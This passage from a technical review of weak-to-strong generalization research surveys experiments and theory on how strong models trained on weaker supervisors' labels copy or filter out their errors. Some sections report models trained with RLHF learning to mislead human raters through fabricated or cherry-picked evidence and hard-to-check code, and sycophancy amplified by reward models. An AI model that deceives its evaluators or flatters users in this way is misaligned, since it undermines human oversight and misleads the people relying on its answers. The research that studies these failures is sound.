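*MechELK* (2026) comes closer to the original problem, describing a method that locates candidate representations of knowledge, tests whether they affect the output, and steers the model to express them. The method identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. This is a good result for recovering answers that a model fails to give, but it would be evidence against a human simulator only if the cases included questions that a well-informed person would also get wrong.

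## Evidence that strong models copy their supervisors' errors

A student can fit its weak labels more closely by learning to predict its supervisor's mistakes. Whether it learns to do this depends on how many labels it sees and how predictable the mistakes are.

### How many labels it takes

In a simplified example, a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions and gets 30% of them wrong, and the student has only two possible explanations of the labels. The first, "true answer plus noise", gives each label a 0.7 probability of matching the truth. The second, "what the supervisor says", predicts the labels themselves, including the mistakes. A label that an explanation gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so a better explanation needs fewer bits in total.

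"True answer plus noise" costs, on average,

0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) ≈ 0.88 bits per label.

If the student can predict the supervisor well enough to give every label a probability of 0.99, imitation needs only log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01 bits per label, about 0.87 fewer than the true concept. Suppose pretraining gave the true concept a 1,000-bit advantage, making the student initially treat it as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times more probable than imitation. About 1,150 labels would cancel that advantage.

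Even a good predictor of the supervisor will sometimes be wrong, which raises the cost of imitation:

| Share of the supervisor's answers the student can predict | Cost of imitation per label | Saving per label | Labels needed to cancel 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.80 bits | about 1,250 |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.41 bits | about 2,400 |
| 80% | 0.72 bits | 0.16 bits | about 6,300 |
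| 70% (errors are random) | 0.88 bits | none | no number is enough |

In the last row, the best guess about the supervisor's answer is the true answer. Unpredictable errors therefore remove the rival explanation, as long as the labels are right more often than not.

Nobody has measured the head start in a real model, and 1,000 bits is an invented figure. In real training, a student can also learn one kind of mistake at a time, rather than choosing once between two complete explanations. A simple kind, such as getting every long question wrong, might take very few labels to learn. Three testable predictions still follow from the example: copying should increase as training goes on, random errors should do little harm, and easily predicted errors should do the most harm.

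### Copying in OpenAI's experiments

Burns and colleagues saw copying increase during training. On the ChatGPT reward modeling task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy rose and then fell well before the end of its first pass through the training data. Since it had not yet seen any example twice, it was learning a general pattern in the supervisor's errors rather than memorizing individual labels. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy usually kept rising.

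Stopping each run at its most accurate point would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modeling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that point requires correct labels. On the language tasks, stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels captured only about a third of the benefit. This is expected, because a student that has begun to copy its supervisor's errors keeps getting better at matching weak labels.

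Agreement above the supervisor's accuracy is another sign that a student is copying errors, because a perfect student would agree with its supervisor only when the supervisor is right. Suppose that on questions with two possible answers, the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time, and they agree 85% of the time. The student must then have copied two-thirds of the supervisor's errors, corrected the other third, and added a few of its own. In the OpenAI experiments, agreement under naive fine-tuning was consistently high and often well above the supervisor's accuracy.

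Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. Agreement with the supervisor fell with student size on all three kinds of task, and on the language tasks it fell most clearly on the questions the supervisor got wrong. The researchers found this surprising because larger models have more capacity to fit whatever labels they train on.

Larger models may copy fewer of a small supervisor's errors because they have a better grasp of the task, which gives the true concept a greater advantage over imitation. Or they may find a small model's mistakes hard to predict, and so gain less from imitating them. Burns and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, at least when fine-tuning data is limited, and note that earlier work had found it surprisingly hard for one network to match another's predictions. The difference matters for human supervision because a better grasp of the task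 would help against any supervisor's errors, whereas difficulty in predicting small models would not stop a student from copying people.

### Training a student to trust itself

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that reinforces the student's own answers:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's probability that the answer is yes, w is the weak label (also a probability), and f̂ is the student's answer rounded to 0 or 1. CE, the cross-entropy, grows as the student's probability moves away from the target. Minimizing this loss is equivalent to training the student on the single target (1 − α)w + αf̂. For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training.

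Suppose the weak label is 0.2 and the student predicts 0.8, which rounds to 1. Naive fine-tuning pulls the prediction toward 0.2. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so the prediction stays the same. A student that predicts 0.55 gets the same target, which turns a slight preference into a strong one whether or not that preference is correct.

On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It worked mainly by making students copy fewer mistakes. In a few cases, students agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels they had trained on. But the loss slightly hurt smaller students and did little when the supervisor and student were close in size.

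The confidence loss also assumes that half the answers are "yes". The researchers set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes", which suits their benchmarks because they had balanced them in advance. This balancing made little difference for most tasks but helped significantly in a few, and related losses did badly without it or on very unbalanced data. If only one program in a hundred is malicious, a half-and-half threshold would push the model toward classifying half of them as malicious. Burns and colleagues suggest estimating the correct share of "yes" answers from the supervisor's predictions, but a supervisor that misses most malicious programs will also get the share wrong.

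EleutherAI's replication found at most a small benefit from the confidence loss. Training with it did better than ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). This is consistent with the OpenAI result, because EleutherAI's models were in the size range where the loss made little difference in OpenAI's experiments too.

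EleutherAI also tried training a fresh copy of the student on the trained student's labels and, separately, removing the 10% of weak labels that differed most from the predictions of a probe on the student. Neither helped consistently. The team concludes that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already elicit nearly all of these models' latent knowledge of the tasks. If so, copying the supervisors' errors was not what limited the students' performance.

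### Equally accurate labels, different mistakes

Burns and colleagues directly tested the effect of predictable supervisor errors by building supervisors that a student could copy exactly. Each supervisor was a linear probe trained on only the first k of a language model's activations on science questions. The student was a linear probe on all the activations, so it could match the supervisor by ignoring the ones the supervisor didn't use. The student did little better than its supervisor, and the two agreed much more often than the supervisor was right.

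The researchers then replaced the labels with correct answers, flipping some at random to keep the accuracy the same. The student did far better than these labels. In a third version, they added random noise to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 activations. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that the supervisor had before the noise, so it filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

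Fine-tuned students behaved similarly. For each language dataset, the researchers made several sets of labels with the same number of errors on different questions, such as the longest, the shortest, a random selection, or those the ceiling model found hardest. PGR varied greatly between the label sets. Students learned to copy errors on long questions much faster than they learned to copy a real weak model's errors. When the errors were random, students' accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

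A supervisor's accuracy therefore doesn't reliably predict how well its student will do. With enough labels that are 70% correct, a student could do nearly as well as if it had been trained on perfect labels, or it could be right only 70% of the time.

### Putting the supervisor's answer in the prompt

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the weak supervisor's label to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" (or "incorrect"), so the student could imitate the supervisor simply by reading the label.

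| Training | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the verdict in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

The students presumably knew as much about the tasks as before, including the latent concept, but they could now more easily find a rule that fitted the labels perfectly. Training on the labels therefore no longer led them to the latent concept. The confidence loss still helped noticeably on several tasks, which is why its average varied so much (±0.108).

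A real supervisor's answer doesn't appear in the question, but a model that predicts people extremely well can work out what a reviewer would say almost as easily as it could read it. The student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments probably had few features suited to predicting a small language model's mistakes, since predicting the pretraining text would rarely have required them. The same text is full of human misconceptions and oversights, so future models will probably start with the parts of a human simulator. Burns and colleagues call this difference between their experiments and the real problem "imitation saliency".

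Present results may therefore be too optimistic. Larger students tend to copy fewer of their supervisors' errors, but this trend could reverse with human labels, because larger models are also better at predicting people. It might not reverse, since a larger model's grasp of the truth would also improve. In the simplified example, both the head start and the saving per label would grow, and no experiment has measured which grows faster.

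### Human raters

There is good evidence that reward models learn some of their raters' biases. A reward model is a student trained on labels from people, who tend to like being agreed with. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of human preference data in which raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. A reward model can fit such data better by giving higher scores to agreement itself.

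Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when developers then train an assistant against the reward model. In the idealized version of this training, the assistant's probability of giving response y becomes proportional to

(original probability of y) × exp(β × reward of y)

where β measures how hard training pushes toward high reward. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time, and endorsing it earns 1 point more than correcting it. At β = 1, the model endorses the belief 40% of the time, and at β = 3, 83% of the time. A model that starts out endorsing it only 1% of the time reaches just 17% at β = 3. A model that is already confident of the truth therefore has some protection against a biased reward, but it loses this protection as training pushes harder.

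Shapira and colleagues found experimentally that the reward favored agreement over correction on a nontrivial fraction of prompts, and that the size of this preference predicted which way the assistant's behavior would shift.

The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to collect several opinions and keep the labels on which people agree. This works against independent mistakes, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share biases that checking for agreement would not remove. Removing only the independent mistakes could even make the labels easier to imitate, because the remaining errors are the predictable ones.

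In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on people directly. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For question answering, they used two reward models, one based on people's judgments of such arguments and one on general chat preferences. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

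The researchers then paid 35 readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after this training, giving the readers three minutes per question and the programmers ten. The answers were barely more correct after training, but people approved them more often in every case. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that people accepted.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
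|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general chat reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The question-answering model learned to make up or cherry-pick evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. A probe that almost perfectly detected deliberately planted flaws in another model (AUROC 0.993) did no better than chance at detecting these wrong answers.

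This is strong evidence that ordinary training can produce models that exploit human mistakes without anyone intending it. It is weaker evidence about weak-to-strong generalization, which requires the model to represent correct answers that its supervisor gets wrong. These were small models on hard tasks, and they may not have represented the correct answers at all. The failed probe is consistent with that, though it may also have failed because it was designed to detect the wrong thing.

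A direct test would use a task that the student has been shown to understand but that people often get wrong when they hurry. Researchers could train one copy of the student on people's labels and another on equally accurate labels from a small model, then compare how many of its supervisor's errors each copy repeats.

### Cows in the desert

Real supervisors often make systematic mistakes because they have learned a shortcut. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands in a pasture, a classifier may learn to recognize pastures rather than cows. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied whether students inherit such shortcuts. They used four image collections in which an irrelevant feature, such as the background, usually goes with the right answer. In the original training data, at most 5% of the images were exceptions.

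The researchers varied the share of exceptions separately in the supervisor's training data and in the images it labeled for the student. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, giving the student more exceptions increased its advantage over the supervisor. When the supervisor had learned the shortcut, the student still outperformed it if the student's images had the same small share of exceptions as the supervisor's training data, but this advantage shrank as the student's images became more balanced.

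More balanced data made things worse because a biased supervisor labeled it. Such a supervisor consistently mislabels images like a cow in the desert, so adding more of them without correcting the labels trains the student further on the supervisor's mistake. Developers who add difficult cases to make a student more robust could run into the same problem if reviewers consistently misjudge those cases.

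Liu and colleagues reduced the damage by training the student a second time, using only the images on which it was most confident and a loss that penalizes disagreement less:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability that the student gives the weak label. If q is 0.5, this loss never exceeds 2, whereas ordinary cross-entropy grows without limit as p approaches 0. A student can therefore confidently reject a label at a limited cost. The second round of training improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, by 4% to 12% in relative terms depending on the dataset.

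When the supervisor was biased and the student's images were balanced, selecting confident images helped partly by removing many of the exceptions. This works around the supervisor's mistakes more than it teaches the student to recognize cows. It is also unclear how widely the remedy applies, since Burns and colleagues had tried the same loss on language models and seen no improvement. (The image students only trained a final classification layer on top of frozen networks.)

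### Preferences that do not transfer

A student can match the ceiling on data like its training data and still learn something narrower than the intended concept. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They used three datasets of preferences about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained each student on one dataset and tested it on the other two of the same kind.

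On the dataset they had trained on, naive students came within 1.01 percentage points of the ceiling on average. On the other datasets, they fell 6.37 points short. It would be easy to blame the weak labels, but they account for only 1.15 of those points. Students that trained on correct labels from the first dataset also transferred poorly. Most of the problem was therefore not copying. The students had learned what people preferred in one particular dataset, which is a different failure of selection and one that better labels from the same source would not fix. (The datasets may also disagree about what counts as helpful.)

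The confidence loss hardly changed the average, with gaps of 1.56 and 6.27 points. A method called Anchor did better. It penalizes the student for moving its final-layer activations away from those of the original pretrained model:

L = (loss on weak labels) + λ × (mean squared change in activations)

With Anchor, students slightly exceeded the ceiling on familiar data and fell 5.45 points short of it on unfamiliar data. Weak labels accounted for only 0.23 of those points. This supports the idea that pretrained models already contain a fairly general concept of a good response, and that fine-tuning on weak labels can pull a student away from it. But Anchor did not always work, since one student still judged unfamiliar responses 2.61 points less accurately than its supervisor.

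(One student's PGR was 1,537.5%, because the ceiling was barely more accurate than the supervisor.)

### Throwing out the bad labels

Developers can also try to remove the errors before training the student. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network on questions with known answers to predict, from a supervisor's activations, whether the supervisor's answer was right. They then used the network to score the supervisor's labels on other datasets and kept only the highest-scoring labels. On general-knowledge questions, 98% of the labels they kept were correct.

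The clearest result comes from OLMo2-13B, with a supervisor that got 43.1% of these questions right:

| Training for OLMo2-13B | Accuracy | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 0% |
| Unfiltered weak labels | 74.7% | 12.2% |
| Filtered weak labels | 80.9% | 95.9% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 100% |

(The last column measures improvement over the untrained student. PGR measures improvement over the supervisor, so the two are not comparable.)

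The student trained on unfiltered labels copied few of its supervisor's errors. Although more than half of the supervisor's answers were wrong, the student became slightly more accurate than before. The wrong labels mostly kept it from improving further.

Results on chess puzzles were mixed. With a supervisor that solved only 6.9% of the puzzles, Qwen3-14B reached 38.1% on unfiltered labels. Filtering the labels raised this to 44.1%, above the 39.9% it reached with correct labels. Most of the gain over correct labels came from the filter's selection of puzzles, since the same puzzles with the official answers gave 43.6%. The small remaining difference may come from moves that a chess engine rated above the official answer. The filter also favored easier puzzles, but that does not explain Qwen3-14B's result, because unfiltered labels on an equally easy selection gave only 35.9%. OLMo2-13B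 reached 41.5% with filtered labels, well below the 54.5% it reached with correct ones.

Training a series of models, with each student supervising the next, raised Qwen3-14B further, to 48.2%. In earlier work by Burns and colleagues, such chains also helped with chess, but they helped only slightly with language tasks in preliminary experiments and not at all with reward modeling.

The filter got worse when the researchers moved it to a different kind of task, so developers would need similar questions with known answers, which they may not have. The filter also uses the supervisor's activations, and human supervisors have none that developers can read. A filter for human labels would have to use other signs of error, such as how long a reviewer took. It would also learn from cases that somebody could check, so it might miss mistakes that everyone makes.

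### Choosing a supervisor

If a student copies some errors and filters out others, the most accurate supervisor isn't necessarily the best one. For example, a student that is right 60% of the time can reach 75% after training with a supervisor that is right 70% of the time, if the two models know different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examined this with 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, measuring how similar each student was to its supervisor before training. The benefit of training depended on how well the two models complemented each other as well as on the supervisor's accuracy.

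*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) makes the same point with an exact example for linear students. In two situations, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. One way to get these numbers is to split the supervisor's error into two parts, 4 and 1, and suppose that the student would have an error of 2 even with correct labels. If the student can represent only the smaller part, it inherits that part and its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it can represent only the larger part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher than its supervisor's.

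In one of Li and Cai's simulations, supervisors' accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with their value to the student when errors pointed equally in all directions, but only 0.34 when the errors had more structure. They tested only artificial data, so the size of the difference for real supervisors is unknown. They also prove that, without further assumptions, even unlimited unlabeled data isn't enough to determine which supervisor is better for a given student. Developers would need at least some correct labels to choose between, say, a panel of experts and a smaller model.

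## Mathematical accounts of when weak labels are enough

In Li and Cai's example, a student inherits only the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent. Several theories build on this idea to work out when flawed labels are enough. Their learners are much simpler than language models, but it is clear exactly what each student starts with.

### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treat fine-tuning as choosing a simple function on top of a fixed pretrained network. The student has a class of predictors to choose from, such as all weighted sums of its final activations, and picks the one closest to the supervisor's labels. The distance between two predictors is their average squared difference on new inputs:

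d(f, g) = average of (f(x) − g(x))²

The theorem has two conditions. The class must be convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two predictors in it is also in it, which holds for weighted sums of fixed activations. The true task must also be in the class. Then

d(student, truth) ≤ d(supervisor, truth) − d(student, supervisor)

The last term, the misfit, measures how much the student's predictions differ from its supervisor's after training. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

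The proof is geometric, with each predictor as a point and d as the squared distance between points. The student is the point in the class nearest to the supervisor. One line runs from the student to the supervisor and another from the student to the truth. If the angle between them were less than 90°, a small step toward the truth would also bring the student closer to the supervisor. Because the class is convex and contains the truth, that step would stay inside the class, so the student could not have been the nearest point. The angle is therefore at least 90°, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras' theorem. For weighted sums the angle is exactly 90°, so the two sides of the inequality are equal.

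The result fails if the true task is outside the class of predictors available to the student. Suppose the correct answers to two questions are 0 and 1, the supervisor answers 0 and 0.9, and every predictor in the class answers 0 to the second question. The supervisor's error is 0.005. The student answers 0 to both, so the misfit is 0.405 and its error is 0.5. If the inequality held, the student's error would be below zero. The student disagrees with its supervisor because it can't express the right answer, so a large misfit indicates improvement over the supervisor only if the student's representation is good enough.

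The student's representation can be imperfect. If the best predictor in the class has a small error ε, the bound worsens by an amount that grows like √ε. Charikar and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data and on predicting the properties of molecules, and the student's improvement matched the misfit almost exactly. They suggest choosing the supervisor whose error minus the misfit is smallest. Developers can measure the misfit without correct answers, but they need correct answers to measure the supervisor's error.

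### Which errors a student copies

The misfit is known only after training, but *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) shows how to predict beforehand which errors the student will copy. The analysis is again for models that fit weighted sums of fixed activations.

One account divides each model's representation into a principal part and a remainder. The principal part consists of the directions in which a limited training set reliably reflects the whole population, which are usually the directions in which the activations vary most. A student can use the remainder to memorize training examples, but this barely affects its answers to new questions.

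Let y be the list of n correct answers. P_w keeps the part of y that the weak model can express through its principal representations, and P_s does the same for the strong model. (With regularization, both also shrink what they keep.) The theorem compares the student with the ceiling model trained on correct answers:

average squared difference ≈ ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

The expression (I − P_w)y is the supervisor's error, the part of the correct answers that the supervisor can't express. Applying P_s to this error keeps the part that the student can express, which is the part the student copies. The proof establishes these two steps separately.

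In the paper's simplest example, the correct answer has a variance of 1, and the weak model has one useful feature, √0.6 · (correct answer) + √0.4 · noise. Its best prediction is 0.6 times the correct answer plus some noise, which gives an error of 0.40. Of this, 0.16 comes from predicting values that are too small and 0.24 from the noise. The strong model has a feature for the correct answer but none for the noise, so it reproduces the underestimates but not the noise, and its error is 0.16. The misfit on new examples is 0.24, which equals the drop in error from 0.40 to 0.16, in line with the misfit inequality.

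However, this student fits the weak labels almost perfectly on its training examples. So EleutherAI's conclusion that weak-to-strong generalization depends on not minimizing the training loss too well doesn't hold for every student. Memorizing a supervisor's errors is harmless if it doesn't affect the student's answers to new questions.

Computing the copied error requires the correct answers, so Xue and colleagues also derive an upper bound that doesn't. It uses the operator norm ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖, which is the largest value that ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖ can take for any y of length 1. They tested this measure on 52 language models in two experiments:

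- 22 embedding models supervised a stronger one, NV-Embed-v2, on the justice and commonsense parts of ETHICS.
- 28 smaller language models supervised Qwen-7B on science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension. This experiment used full fine-tuning, which the theory does not cover.

The measure correlated strongly with the student's error in both. On reading comprehension, this strong correlation also held among the smaller supervisors, where the size of their activations predicted the error poorly.

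This is good evidence that the overlap between two models' representations matters. But the measure predicts the student's error, not its improvement over the supervisor, so part of the correlation may reflect better supervisors producing better students. It also has four adjustable settings in each experiment, and developers would need a way to choose them without correct answers. The measure doesn't overturn Li and Cai's proof that unlabeled data can't determine which supervisor is better, since it only limits how bad the result can be across all possible tasks. With human supervisors, developers would have no activations from which to compute P_w.

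### The task as a latent concept

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, are more pessimistic about naive fine-tuning. In their theory, a strong model's answer y to a question x comes from a mixture of latent concepts:

P(y | x) = Σₖ αₖ · N(y; βₖ·x, σ²)

The model uses concept k with probability αₖ, and its answer is then normally distributed with mean βₖ·x and variance σ². The intended task is one of these concepts, k*. The supervisor has the right concept but a poor version of it, either because it uses a flawed β_w in place of the correct β or adds noise.

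For example, suppose developers want a model to talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon-7B answers like a pirate but wrongly names John Wayne. GPT-3.5 can give the right answer, Paul Newman, but does not normally talk like a pirate.

Somerstep and colleagues represent naive fine-tuning as fitting the weak labels with a pull of strength η toward the original model. If the supervisor is flawed, the student's average error is at least

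(1/(1+η))² · B_w + (η/(1+η))² · B_s

plus a third term that is never negative. B_w and B_s are the squared biases of the supervisor and the original strong model. The trained student is a weighted average of the two, and both are wrong about the task in ways that do not cancel. More labels don't help. The student can still beat its supervisor, since with B_w = 0.2, B_s = 0.5 and η = 0.2 the two terms come to only 0.15, but its error can't approach zero.

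This is consistent with the misfit inequality. The student here can fit any weighted sum of its inputs, including the supervisor's flawed one. If η is 0 and there are enough labels, the student copies the supervisor, so the misfit is zero and the inequality does not guarantee any improvement.

The remedy is to restrict the student to concepts the strong model already has:

1. Put some weakly labeled examples in the strong model's prompt.
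2. Add a new question and let the unmodified model answer it.
3. Repeat this for many questions, then fine-tune the model on its new answers.

If the model treats the examples as independent evidence, it weighs each concept by αₖ and by how well the concept predicts the examples' labels. The weak labels therefore influence only which concept it uses, and the answer comes from its own version of that concept. With m examples in the prompt and n new answers, the student's error is at most a constant times

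dσ²/n + Σ (αₖ/αₖ*) · exp(−mρ)

where d is the dimension of the inputs, the sum is over the wrong concepts, and ρ is larger for better supervisors. The first term is ordinary estimation error, and the second reflects the chance of using the wrong concept. Low salience corresponds to a small αₖ*, and it is cheap to overcome. If ρ is 0.2, making the intended concept a thousand times less probable at the start costs only about ln(1000)/0.2 ≈ 35 more examples.

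In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini learned the pirate style from Llama-2-7B, and GPT-4o graded GPT-4o-mini's answers to 100 TruthfulQA questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Method | Content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| New answers from in-context examples | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Weak labels passed through GPT-3.5 Turbo first | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Weak labels mixed with the student's own answers | 7.92 | 2.38 |

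The last method replaces the confidence loss, which the researchers could not use without access to the model's weights. Only the in-context method did well on both. On math word problems, naive fine-tuning often made GPT-3.5 Turbo substantially less accurate, while training on the new labels improved its accuracy. GPT-4o-mini gained little from either. Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student outperforms the same model without weak supervision, which a positive PGR does not guarantee.

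### Turning neurons toward a known feature

Full fine-tuning also changes what a network represents. In OpenAI's experiments, it made the right concept easier for a probe to read. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study this process in a two-layer network that learns a reward made up of several tasks:

r(x) = Σₖ rₖ(θₖ·x)

Each task depends on the input x only through x's position along one direction, θₖ. Pretraining has given each task its own group of neurons in the strong model and narrowed θₖ to a subspace of s dimensions, much smaller than the input space, without determining θₖ itself. The weak model is a small network specialized in one target task. The cosine between each of its neurons and the target direction is at least 1 − e_w, where e_w is the weak model's alignment error.

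The strong model generates inputs, nearly all of them in the target subspace. The weak model scores each one, the algorithm transforms the score z into z·exp(z), and the strong model takes a gradient step. After roughly s^(3/2) steps, a constant fraction of the target neurons point along the target direction with an alignment error of about 1/√s.

The proof tracks how this alignment grows. A random direction in the subspace overlaps with the target by about 1/√s at the start, and the transformation makes each step multiply this overlap by a constant slightly above 1. Without the transformation, growth on a fourth-degree task would depend on the cube of the overlap, which is initially tiny. The rest of the proof shows that the neurons don't drift far out of the subspace while the overlap grows.

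More training can reduce the student's alignment error further, but the theorem guarantees a reduction only to roughly the largest of three quantities: the weak model's alignment error, its output error, and the share of inputs outside the target subspace. The theorem therefore does not show that the student becomes better than its supervisor at the target task. Awano and Suzuki count the result as weak-to-strong generalization because the student learns the target feature while keeping its features for other tasks, which the weak model lacks. They prove that those features stay nearly unchanged if the other tasks have enough neurons or little enough weight in the reward.

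In a simulation with two related tasks, target neurons that started with enough overlap reached an alignment of about 0.95, and the other task's neurons stayed at about 1.0. Standard fine-tuning on correct labels did worse, with the other task's neurons turning toward the target direction and reaching 0.8 before the target neurons had converged.

The advantage comes largely from using the pretrained model to select relevant inputs, not from weak labels being better than correct ones. The standard method differed in more than its labels, since it drew inputs from the whole space and did not transform the scores. With correct labels on the same selected inputs, the theorem's guarantee would be stronger. Awano and Suzuki leave the output layer out of their analysis, so they prove that the student learns the feature but not that its outputs reflect it.

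### What each theory has to assume

| Theory | Existence | Salience | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues | Assumes the true task is in the student's class | Plays no part | Follows as far as the student can't express the supervisor's errors |
| Xue and colleagues | Assumes it if the student is to be accurate, not just close to the ceiling | Assumes the task is in the principal representations | Follows for errors outside those representations |
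| Somerstep and colleagues | Assumes the task is one of the model's concepts | Enters as the starting probability αₖ* | Follows for the in-context method; naive fine-tuning keeps some bias |
| Awano and Suzuki | Assumes the right subspace, but not the direction | Assumes relevant inputs; training then makes the feature more prominent | Follows up to the limit set by the supervisor's errors |

None of the theories derives the match premise. Each defines the truth by a formula and tests the student on the kinds of inputs the formula covers, so what people meant is not a separate question.

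The theoretical results in which a student selects the intended concept apply only to students that can't readily predict their supervisor. If the labels come from reviewers and the student has a good model of what they would say, its misfit can be zero and its principal representations can include the reviewers' errors. In-context examples would also favor "what the reviewers would say" over the intended concept, because it fits the labels better. Somerstep and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the supervisor's flawed version of the task is unrelated to the strong model's other concepts. That assumption is plausible when the supervisor is a small language model, but much less so when it is a person.

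### Improvement without a richer concept

A student can also outperform its supervisor without having a better concept of the task. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that early stopping can be enough. The networks have no pretraining. Their first layer is random and fixed, and only the output weights are trained. The supervisor has a limited number of neurons, and the student has infinitely many. By time t, the student has learned a share 1 − exp(−ψᵢt) of the i-th component of the supervisor's function, where ψᵢ is larger for simpler components.

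If the true task is simple, the student learns it early, while much of the supervisor's error lies in complex components that take longer to learn. Stopping at the right time can reduce the student's error to roughly the square of the supervisor's, so a supervisor error of 0.01 can lead to a student error on the order of 0.0001. For this kind of network, the result relies on an approximation that simulations support. If training continues indefinitely, the student reproduces the supervisor. The improvement can also be smaller for tasks that mix simple and complex components, because the components need different stopping times.

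Regularization, which penalizes large weights, can have a similar effect. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes students that outperform supervisors trained with too little regularization.

The two models may also just make different use of the same knowledge. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, consider a supervisor and a student that could both do the task almost perfectly with enough data. The supervisor has learned from a small set of noisy labels, so its error is proportional to its number of relevant features, d_w. The student's error is proportional, by the same factor, to

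d_both + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_both)

where d_s is the student's number of features, d_both measures how many the two models share, and N is the number of weak labels. If d_w is 100, d_s is 50, d_both is 10 and N is 5,000, the supervisor's error is proportional to 100 and the student's to 10.9. For example, a supervisor might identify cars by their design and a student by their logos. To the student, the supervisor's mistakes about design look like random noise, which averages out over many cars.

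*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) removes even this difference. Its supervisor and student are the same kind of linear model with p weights, and both train to convergence without regularization. Given m weak labels, the student finds the smallest weights that fit them. If m is at least p, it copies the supervisor exactly. If m is smaller, it keeps only part of what the supervisor learned, mostly in the directions where inputs vary most. This helps when the supervisor's errors lie mostly in the other directions.

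The best number of labels depends on how quickly the variance falls off across directions. If the variance in the i-th direction is i^(−α), with α between 1 and 2, the student improves for every m that is a fixed fraction of p. For α between 2 and about 2.4, the student improves only if m exceeds a critical fraction of p. If inputs vary equally in all directions, the student never improves.

These results don't rely on pretraining, but they still require something like salience. The intended task has to lie mostly in the directions that the student learns first or retains best. In a language model, pretraining is a likely reason why a concept such as honesty would lie in those directions.

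### Telling the explanations apart

Yao and colleagues, who tested hundreds of partly pretrained models, also have a theory of why pretraining matters. The true concept is a direction v*, the supervisor uses a different direction, and pretraining finds the most prominent direction in the data. When the concept is hard enough, a student that starts from a random direction w learns almost nothing, even from correct labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to the input dimension. If w starts close enough to v*, the gradient of the loss on weak labels satisfies

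gradient · (w − v*) ≥ μ‖w − v*‖² − φ‖w − v*‖

Here μ measures how strongly training pulls the student toward the truth, and φ is an upper bound on the bias from weak labels. Training moves the student toward v* as long as its distance from v* is greater than φ/μ. For three common types of network unit, the proof guarantees this only within 0.6° to 6.1° of v*, but in simulations it was true as far as about 50° away.

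The theorem guarantees an improvement only over supervisors outside this region. The gradient is zero at the supervisor's direction, because a student there fits the weak labels perfectly. If that direction is inside the region, the inequality implies that φ/μ is at least the supervisor's distance from v*. The bound on the student's squared distance levels off at 2(φ/μ)² or higher, which is then at least twice the supervisor's squared distance. In simulations, well-initialized students reached lower error than the supervisor, but with long training their error slowly rose back toward the supervisor's.

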